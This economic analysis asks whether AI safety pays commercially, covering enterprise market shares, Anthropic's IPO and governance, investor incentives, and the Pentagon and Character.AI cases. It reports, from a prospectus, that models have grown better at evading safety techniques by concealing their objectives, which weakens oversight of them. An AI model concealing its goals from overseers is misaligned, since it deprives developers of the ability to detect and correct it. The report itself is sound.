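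Revenue gives a rough check on these surveys. About half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, or $5 billion, came from businesses. That would be about $7 billion under Anthropic's accounting method. According to Sacra, customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year bring in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That share would be about $12.6 billion of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore seems to lead clearly in sales to businesses.

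Chinese developers of open-weight models have a larger share of use than of spending. According to the survey estimates given by 岳, open-weight models' share of American businesses' tokens (the units of text a model processes) rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026. Their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent over the same year, because they averaged $0.13 per million tokens against about $0.70 for closed models. Chinese models took 89 percent of the open-weight spending. Moonshot's Kimi had 61 percent, DeepSeek 15 percent, Z.ai's GLM 11 percent and Alibaba's Qwen 3 percent, compared with 7 percent for Meta's Llama. Customers can also run open-weight models on their own machines without paying the developer, so revenue understates how widely the models are used.

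### Does the safety-focused firm sell most because it is safe?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in the safety index, in that order, and they come in the same order in API spending. This is weak evidence that safety attracts buyers, because three companies can easily line up by chance and the direction of cause is unclear. A developer with more revenue can hire more safety researchers and publish more about their work, both of which raise its index score.

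The pattern does not hold among open-weight developers. American businesses spend more on DeepSeek's models than on Meta's, Z.ai's or Alibaba's, although DeepSeek has a lower safety score than all three. Moonshot, the leader in this part of the market, is not among the nine companies graded.

Anthropic's public commitment to safety has changed much less than its sales. The company already presented itself as safety-focused in 2023, when it had 12 percent of the business market, and it had weakened its pledge to pause development by the time it had 55 percent. A safety reputation that stayed roughly the same, or slipped, cannot explain such a large rise. In the passage Willison quotes, Menlo Ventures links the 2024 gains to businesses that dropped GPT-4 after Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more capable.

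Safety might still matter in ways this comparison doesn't show. A bank may consider only suppliers that pass its security review, then choose the most capable of them. Safety would then be a condition of every sale but wouldn't explain why one approved supplier outsells another. Anthropic's alignment work might also make Claude better at following instructions, in which case customers would be paying for the results of safety research without thinking of them as safety. Even if both are true, buyers might still reject a weaker or later model from a more cautious developer.

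### Coding, business customers, price and computing power

Coding is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's rise. PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the second-quarter result to the continued success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and to slower growth at ChatGPT. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses were spending at a rate of $34 billion a year on AI coding products by September 2026, more than on any other type of AI application. Coding agents from the leading AI developers accounted for $24 billion of this, up from $1 billion a year earlier.

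Agent traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, tripled the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model could carry out long tasks with little supervision. By September 2026, agents were using about seven times as many tokens as people were. A developer that charges by the token earns much more from an agent that works all night than from an employee who asks a few questions a day.

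Anthropic seems to have grown mainly by selling more to existing customers, not by winning new ones. Sacra estimates its net revenue retention at roughly 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025, so on a rough calculation, three-quarters of it came from companies that were already customers. Most of the growth came from these companies giving Claude more work, and probably few of them increased their spending ninefold because they thought more highly of Anthropic's safety policies.

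Anthropic also concentrated on businesses, while OpenAI served a huge consumer audience. Pejic considers OpenAI's emphasis on consumers a key mistake. Third-quarter figures give this view some support. OpenAI's business revenue doubled while its total revenue rose by nearly half, which would mean that businesses accounted for most or all of the increase. But a focus on businesses is partly related to safety. Companies may care more than consumers about having a predictable supplier, and a developer with a sober reputation may find it easier to sell to them.

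Low prices cannot explain Anthropic's lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists what developers charged in July per million output tokens.

| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $4.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $6 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25 |
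| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | $50 |

PitchBook argues that token prices reveal little about the cost of a finished task, because an agent may need several attempts. Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens. A model priced at $6 per million tokens that succeeds one time in five costs an average of $30 per success, while a $25 model that succeeds nine times in ten costs about $28. The company using the cheaper model also has to pay someone to find four failures for every success. Buyers will therefore pay a good deal for reliability, a form of safety they can see.

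The supply of computing power limits how much a developer can sell, however much customers like its product. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had to buy about $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. Nolan reports that this capacity costs significantly more than Anthropic's long-term contracts and was the main reason for its operating loss. A company pays such prices only if it expects more work than its own machines can handle. Supply may therefore have held back Anthropic's sales, but that does not explain why customers wanted Claude.

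### When a rival caught up

The third quarter of 2026 came closer to testing customer loyalty. OpenAI released strong new models in July and cut its prices. If many businesses had chosen Anthropic for its caution, they would have had little reason to leave when a less cautious rival became more attractive.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to about 49 percent. Kitson reports that OpenAI was also growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers by late August. He concludes that businesses regularly change suppliers as new models come out. But customers did not rush to leave Anthropic, whose share of the two companies' combined revenue was 63 percent in both quarters and whose lead widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion.

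Observers attributed the slowdown mostly to the products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites disappointment with several versions of Claude Opus, a strong competing model from OpenAI, and possibly the season. Ara Kharazian, an economist quoted by Kitson, thinks OpenAI's new products appealed to developers while Anthropic's expensive Fable model struggled. Nolan finds that price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

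Kharazian and Mowshowitz both mention another obstacle, the data storage rules that came with Fable. Anthropic told users that it would keep their data for 30 days, and some objected. Developers often keep such records to investigate misuse. If that was Anthropic's purpose, the episode is a small example of an alignment tax, because a measure meant to protect other people put customers off. Two goals that are both called safety would also be in conflict, since a customer's data is most secure if the developer never stores it.

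The quarter's sales figures are not enough to determine how much customers value caution, because OpenAI improved its models and lowered its prices at the same time, and Anthropic changed its products too.

### What businesses say about their choices

In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey quoted by Willison, businesses most often said they had moved to a new language model for security and safety, which 46 percent cited. Price was cited by 44 percent, performance by 42 percent and expanded capabilities by 41 percent. Taken alone, this is the best survey evidence that safety helps sell models.

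The survey is weaker evidence of demand for safety than it appears. The percentages add up to 173, so respondents could give several reasons, and the totals don't show which one decided the purchase. Only five percentage points separate the first reason from the last. More importantly, the question combined security with safety. A manager worried that a supplier might leak customer records would give the same answer as one worried about a model helping terrorists, and the first worry is surely far more common in a purchasing department.

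Later surveys put more weight on performance. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), another Menlo Ventures survey, covered more than 150 technical leaders. In its announcement, which appears in BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), the firm concluded that "performance dictates vendor choice". It made much the same point in its 2026 report, writing that "money follows capability". Price seems to be gaining importance as bills grow. In VentureBeat's September 2026 survey, 23 percent of companies named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11 percent a month earlier.

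These answers don't necessarily contradict the 2024 survey. A company may insist on a minimum level of data security and then choose by performance, and a technical leader who compares models every day will notice differences in performance more than a lawyer would. Buyers can also give reasons that make them look good, since choosing a supplier for its security sounds more responsible than choosing it for its price.

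### What buyers can reward

Buyers benefit directly from reliability and data security, but nearly all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't part of the sale.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each of 300 million people the equivalent of $100,000, and one customer switching to a safer developer lowers its probability by one in a trillion. The switch is worth $30 to the population but only a ten-millionth of a dollar to that customer. A customer who understood the danger perfectly and cared only about its own interests would not pay even a cent more for the safer product.

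A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Like the 2024 business survey, it combined two kinds of safety in one question. It also asked about rules that would bind every developer, so respondents could agree without accepting a worse product than other people had. People can therefore support strict safety rules and still buy from a developer that ignores them, and strong public support for regulation is not evidence that a cautious company could charge more.

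A choice experiment could measure what buyers would pay. Researchers would show people pairs of AI products that differ in ability, price, data protection and safeguards against catastrophe, and ask them to choose. From many such choices they could estimate how strongly each feature affects the decision. The willingness to pay for a feature is then

b_feature / b_price,

where b_feature measures how much the feature raises a product's appeal and b_price how much an extra dollar lowers it. If an independent safety certificate raised the appeal by 0.20 and each extra dollar a month lowered it by 0.05, the certificate would be worth $4 a month to the average buyer. Data protection and catastrophe safeguards would have to be separate features, or the result would be as ambiguous as the surveys. People would also have to spend real money for the answer to be trustworthy. It is easy to promise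 a hypothetical $4, whereas only one in seven Ford buyers in 1956 actually ordered seat belts.

Very large customers have more influence than the average buyer. Five companies supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so any of them could ask for longer testing or an outside audit and expect a serious answer. They might ask in order to protect themselves from lawsuits or embarrassment, although their competitors would also benefit without contributing.

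Some safety work benefits both customers and outsiders. An agent that asks before deleting a database is safer and a better product, so its developer can charge for the improvement. But a developer that holds back a finished model for three months because it might help someone build a weapon offers its customers nothing new during that time, and rivals can use the delay to win them over.

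## Investment and what it shows

A developer that holds back a finished model for three months still has to pay for its staff and data centres. If sales don't cover those costs, investors might, so a cautious firm with patient backers could survive the delay. Investors have backed Anthropic, but they have also put huge sums into its less cautious rivals.

### Where the money has gone

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It raised a further $26 billion through a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). About $2 billion of the $107 billion total went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the rest went to Anthropic.

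At its IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. How successful this was depends on the comparison. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78, and that private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Pejic compares the result with an expected $2 trillion. Both comparisons are fair, because the planned range implied only $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so the price could exceed it and still fall short of $2 trillion. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the first trade on the Nasdaq was at $111.50, which briefly took the company's value past $2 trillion.

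The table sets the offering beside other large funding events, and beside two much smaller companies whose whole business is safety.

| Company | Funding | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private round, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | Public offering and private placement, November 2026 | $107 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Public offering, June 2026 | $75 billion | – |
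| Safe Superintelligence | Private rounds, 2024 and 2025 | $3 billion | $32 billion |
| Goodfire | Private rounds, 2024 to 2026 | About $0.2 billion | $1.25 billion |

OpenAI has also taken the first step towards a listing, confirming in June that it had filed confidentially, which lets the regulator review a company's documents before the public sees them. By July there were reports that it would wait until 2027 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). Pejic thinks OpenAI is stuck. Its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, accounting differences aside, and he expects public investors to value it well below the already reduced $1.25 trillion it had been seeking privately. Selling shares at a lower price than before would raise less cash and make the company look weaker to the next investor.

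xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so its investors also buy a rocket business and a satellite internet service. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic had the highest score in the *AI Safety Index* and xAI one of the lowest, yet within six months public investors gave Anthropic and xAI's parent similar amounts. How much of SpaceX's money was meant for AI is impossible to tell from the share sale.

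Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of investors funding an alignment-first plan. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that year and $2 billion in 2025, with no product or revenue. Investors will evidently fund such a developer, at least when a famous researcher runs it. But the strategy has been under strain. Meta tried to buy the company and then hired away its chief executive, Daniel Gross, and in a November 2025 interview Sutskever said he now saw merit in releasing systems gradually.

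Goodfire sells interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its investors include Anthropic and Menlo Ventures. Anthropic's offering raised roughly 500 times as much as Goodfire had ever raised. That ratio exaggerates how neglected alignment is, since most of the research takes place inside the large developers or at charities. But it does suggest that investors see only a small market for alignment as a separate product. The natural customers are a handful of AI developers, which can do much of the work themselves.

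### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish a prospectus describing its business and whatever might harm it. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to such risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models might improve faster than it could put adequate safeguards in place, and that a serious accident at any developer could lead to public anger and strict rules affecting all of them.

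Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment in its models. These models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes the company's admission that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

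Anthropic said that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. This matters for competition because insurers can charge a dangerous firm more than a careful one, which customers and investors rarely do, but only for losses they can insure.

The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are not necessarily admissions, because investors can sue a company that hid a known danger, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. The warnings also describe harm to Anthropic itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company covered AI's risks to its shareholders but left out much of the harm it could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and notes that the two could overlap, since harm to the public now may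 later cause losses for shareholders. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledged its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, and that this could conflict with its safety practices. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human help, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

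If Mowshowitz has read the plan correctly, Anthropic, the developer best known for caution, has told investors that it must not come second in automating AI research. That automation could make a small lead permanent, and Anthropic expects to lose some of its ability to supervise its models in the process. A fast-deployment developer could have written the same plan. The plan is fairly strong evidence of competitive pressure on developers' practices, because the company is legally liable for what it contains. It is weaker evidence that the pressure is as great as Anthropic believes, because a company asking for $107 billion has a strong incentive to describe the prize as enormous and the race as close.

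### Who can hold Anthropic to its mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to give up profit for safety but does not require them to put the mission first, so they may also decide that safety has been given enough weight.

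Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where outsiders have no right to sue over that balance. Shareholders can sue if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even then, a court will accept a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Someone harmed by an AI system could still sue over the injury, but couldn't make Anthropic keep a promise about testing.

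Anthropic has separated ownership from control by creating five kinds of share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they differ.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders jointly, through a single share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
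| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through a single share | Elects its own group of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders keep their 50.1 percent no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how many of their own they give away. They lose it only when fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days. If they can't reach a majority on how to vote, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

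The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of this structure closest to a safety mechanism. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist hold four of the five trustee seats, and the fifth is vacant. In principle the trustees elect most of the board, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a board of seven on which the trust alone chooses three directors and other shareholders, which means the founders, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must also approve that director. So the founders can keep the trust from filling a majority of the board seats with people they oppose.

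Critics conclude that nobody can force Anthropic to keep its safety promises. Because the trustees have no authority over everyday decisions, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute doesn't expect the trust to play a key role in governance. A former employee doubted that it has "any meaningful power". *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes both from reporting by The Verge. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, though not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

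Progress on the mission is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) organises the company's work under five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Chakravorti finds that the company's disclosures describe effort more than results. A trustee who wanted to remove a director for neglecting the mission would have no agreed number to cite, unlike a shareholder complaining about profits, who could cite quarterly figures.

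The reply to Tangermann, who writes that Anthropic will answer to its shareholders first once listed, is that the company's structure was designed to protect it from its investors and does this well. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, replace the board or force a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, while concentrating authority among very few people.

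Critics and defenders of the structure mostly address different questions. It lets the founders choose caution at their shareholders' expense but does not require them to. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Predicting whether Anthropic will stay alignment-first therefore requires judging a few people's intentions and whether those intentions will last when caution becomes expensive.

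The arrangement does not seem to have greatly reduced what investors were willing to pay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that public benefit status might lead some of them to pay less, and analysts at PitchBook (2026) treated governance as one of the factors in the price. The shares still sold above the planned price range. Companies controlled by their founders have also done well in the stock market. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That may be because founders can insist on control only when investors are desperate to buy.

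### Why funding does not pick a winner

Pejic argues that cash in frontier AI often turns directly into better models, so the firm with the best access to capital should win. A developer does need to be able to pay for chips to train a frontier model, but the recent record fits the argument badly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue before its offering, despite OpenAI's funding advantage. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The $10 billion it had used understates the capital behind its rise, because cloud companies had paid for many of its data centres.

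Many of the largest investors also back both sides. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from public records. It also joined OpenAI's March 2026 round. Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both companies. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, invested in Safe Superintelligence, and competes with both through Gemini. xAI's parent is one of Anthropic's biggest customers. An investor who invests in every contender expects one of them to make a great deal of money but isn't sure which, so the investments don't show which strategy the investor favours.

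In theory, owners with stakes in several rivals should want a slower race. If Anthropic takes $10 billion of sales from OpenAI, an investor who owns 5 percent of each is no better off, but loses if both rush and suffer an accident. Such an owner resembles the coordinated industry in the formal models, where firms maximise their joint profit. The theory fits poorly here because the partners' shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing power or chips to AI developers and so earn more the faster everyone builds.

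Investors who do choose between developers are mostly choosing on growth. A standard formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is

value = C / (r + λ − g),

where C is the coming year's profit, r the return that investors demand, g the growth rate, and λ the yearly chance that a disaster destroys the company. Suppose that C is $60 billion, r is 10 percent, g is 6 percent and λ is zero. The company is then worth $1.5 trillion. One more percentage point of growth makes it worth $2 trillion. If the extra growth comes from skipping tests, and brings a 1 percent chance of ruin each year, the value returns to exactly $1.5 trillion. Investors would have no reason to prefer the safer version. The harm that such a disaster would do to other people doesn't appear in the formula at all.

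Investors also commit money before they have evidence about safety. They valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when it had no system anyone could test. Anthropic received its $107 billion days before Axios reported that staff at both leading developers feared their strongest unreleased models were not safe enough to release. A shareholder alarmed by such a report can sell only to another investor, so Anthropic keeps the money. The sale can lower the share price, but that matters to the company only if it needs to issue more shares or pay its staff in them.

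It may well need to. Mills put Anthropic's commitments to buy or rent computing power at $750 billion in October, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion by the day of the listing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. The cash Mowshowitz counted and the proceeds of the offering would together cover only about a quarter of it.

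If Anthropic had to pay the $900.9 billion in equal amounts over ten years, it would owe about $7.5 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month, so it would have to grow to meet those payments. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use quickly, and missing one payment could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. These terms add to the cost of delaying a release. Chips that aren't serving customers can run safety tests, but those tests don't bring in revenue to cover the payments.

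These contracts weaken the case for Anthropic's governance. The founders can ignore a shareholder's vote, but they can't ignore a cloud provider with a contract or set the price at which investors will buy new shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all sought listings partly to reach the widest possible range of investors. A company that expects to raise more money from those investors has to care what they think, whoever controls the board.

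### An investor who can lose only the stake

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company causes more damage than it can pay for, they lose only what they invested and the victims bear the rest. This gives investors a reason to prefer a riskier plan than society would choose, even if they know the odds perfectly.

Suppose investors put $100 billion into a developer that can follow one of two plans. Under the fast plan, it has an 80 percent chance of becoming worth $300 billion and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Under the slow plan, it has a 98 percent chance of becoming worth $200 billion and a 2 percent chance of causing the same disaster. The disaster does $1 trillion of damage to other people. The company then has $100 billion left, all of which goes to the victims, so $900 billion of the damage is uncompensated. The table gives expected values in billions of dollars.

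| | Fast plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' expected proceeds | 240 | 196 |
| Investors' gain after the $100 billion stake | 140 | 96 |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | −180 | −18 |
| Gain to investors and victims together | −40 | 78 |

The investors would pay up to $240 billion for a company with the fast plan and only $196 billion for one with the slow plan, even though the fast plan makes investors and victims together worse off and the slow plan makes them better off. The faster developer can therefore raise about 22 percent more by selling the same share of the company. This means capital can select fast deployment even if no investor is reckless, misinformed or intends that result.

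The example leaves out customers. If the fast plan brought them an extra $118 billion of benefit, perhaps through earlier medical advances, the two plans would be equally good for society. People who favour fast deployment often believe the benefits of speed are at least that large.

To reverse the investors' choice, they would have to bear part of the loss beyond their stake. Let L be the additional amount they would have to pay after a disaster. They switch to the slow plan when

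140 − 0.2L < 96 − 0.02L,

or when L exceeds about $244 billion. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect. An insurer charging a fair price for $900 billion of cover would ask $180 billion under the fast plan and $18 billion under the slow one, and the fast plan would become a losing investment. But if insurers could offer only $200 billion of cover, the premiums would be $40 billion and $4 billion, and investors would still prefer the fast plan, by 100 to 92. Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry's capacity is therefore also a warning that this remedy may be too small for the worst accidents.

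Very broad ownership could also help. An index fund that owns shares in every listed company would lose money if an AI disaster damaged the others. If $500 billion of the uncompensated loss fell on companies in the fund, then after subtracting the expected loss, the fast plan would be worth 140 − 100 = $40 billion to its investors as a group and the slow plan 96 − 10 = $86 billion, so they should prefer the slow plan. At Anthropic, though, they hold Class A shares and can't insist on it, because the founders' control limits careful shareholders as much as impatient ones.

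### What share prices can and cannot show

Anthropic's shares had traded for eleven days by 4 December 2026. They opened at $111.50, fell to about $82, just under the offer price, and passed $110 again on 1 December. The rebound added roughly $500 billion to the company's value in a week. Swings this large within two weeks make the share price a poor measure of Anthropic's strategy.

Pejic gives two reasons for the recovery. First, Anthropic joined a major MSCI share index, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares whatever they thought of the company. Second, news broke that its models might have broken some encryption standards. This could endanger anyone who relies on the encryption, but it is also an impressive demonstration of the models' abilities, and investors may have responded to that. Both pieces of news arrived in the same week, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

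Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the movement that they would have expected anyway:

unexpected return = Anthropic's return − β × the market's return,

where β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market. If the remainder ordinarily varies by about 5 percent a day, a single announcement has to move the price by about 10 percent, or $150 billion at the offering's valuation, before it stands out from the noise. Few safety policies would matter that much to shareholders. Averaging 25 comparable announcements would bring the threshold down to about 2 percent, but that would take years of trading.

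The reason for a rise or fall in share price can also be ambiguous. Suppose Anthropic announced that it was withholding a new model for six months and its shares rose. Investors might be rewarding caution, or they might have concluded that a model too dangerous to release must be very powerful and would make Anthropic a fortune later. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals doesn't help much at present, because OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have no daily share price, and the prices of Google and SpaceX depend on many other businesses.

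Share prices are better suited to measuring risks that would hurt one company but not its competitors. If Anthropic's shares fell after an accident while its competitors' rose, investors would presumably expect customers to switch. The risks that most concern alignment researchers are harder to detect in share prices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and investors still paid more for his company than it had planned to ask. They may have taken his estimate seriously, since no other investment would have protected them from such a catastrophe.

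## What happened to firms after safety disputes and failures

A public fight or accident can cost a developer customers and funding as well as moving its share price. When such an event hits one firm and spares a similar one, economists call it a natural experiment, because the second firm gives some idea of what would have happened anyway:

effect of the shock = change at the affected firm − change at the comparable firm.

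If the market favors safety, a developer should gain business after a costly act of caution and lose it after a harmful failure. If the market favors speed, a cautious developer should lose customers to rivals, and one whose product fails harmfully should lose little business as long as the product stays good. Comparing the change in one firm's business with the change in a rival's isolates the effect of such an event only if the two would otherwise have changed similarly. AI developers seldom do, so the cases below are rough experiments at best.

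### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most of the dates in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

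| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| Late February | President Trump says he has told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply-chain risk |
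| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco sets aside one of two designations |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other, by two votes to one |

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the refusal, so a rival was ready to take the business, as the "speed pays" view would predict. Consumers, however, sent Claude's app to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. This is weak evidence that they reward caution, because the app is free to download and heavy news coverage brings downloads whatever the story. People could also side with Anthropic against the government without caring how it tests its models.

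Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent and OpenAI's by 18 percent. The dispute cannot explain all of this 126-point difference, because Anthropic was already growing very fast. Its first-quarter revenue was about twice its rate at the end of 2025, and most of that quarter had passed before the refusal. Demand for its coding tool is a much better explanation. The figures do rule out a mass departure of customers after the government called the company a security risk.

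The lost contract was also small for Anthropic. Its $200 million equaled less than two days of revenue at the second quarter's rate, or 1.7 percent of that quarter's revenue. For a developer a tenth of Anthropic's size, it would have been 17 percent. Losing the same contract would therefore hurt a small alignment-first firm far more than it hurt Anthropic.

The designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or drop purchases, or ask for extra contractual protection. Nobody has published a count of customers who did so.

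The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the government's actions came from a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The appeals court was reviewing a designation under a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive doesn't matter under this law. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, and found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

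Pentagon officials had pointed to Anthropic's power to change Claude's guardrails and weights. They also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever.

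Every developer that keeps control of its models can retrain them, but Anthropic stood out because it had said openly which lawful uses it would refuse. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling discourages other developers from copying Anthropic's limits, whatever ordinary customers think of them. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, so the precedent isn't settled.

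### Character.AI's collapse

Character.AI ran an app where people talked to companion chatbots, most of which other users had created. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. In 2024 the founders and dozens of their staff returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

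Weeks later Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide as a result of extensive, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. The parties later settled, but more lawsuits followed. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders as defendants.

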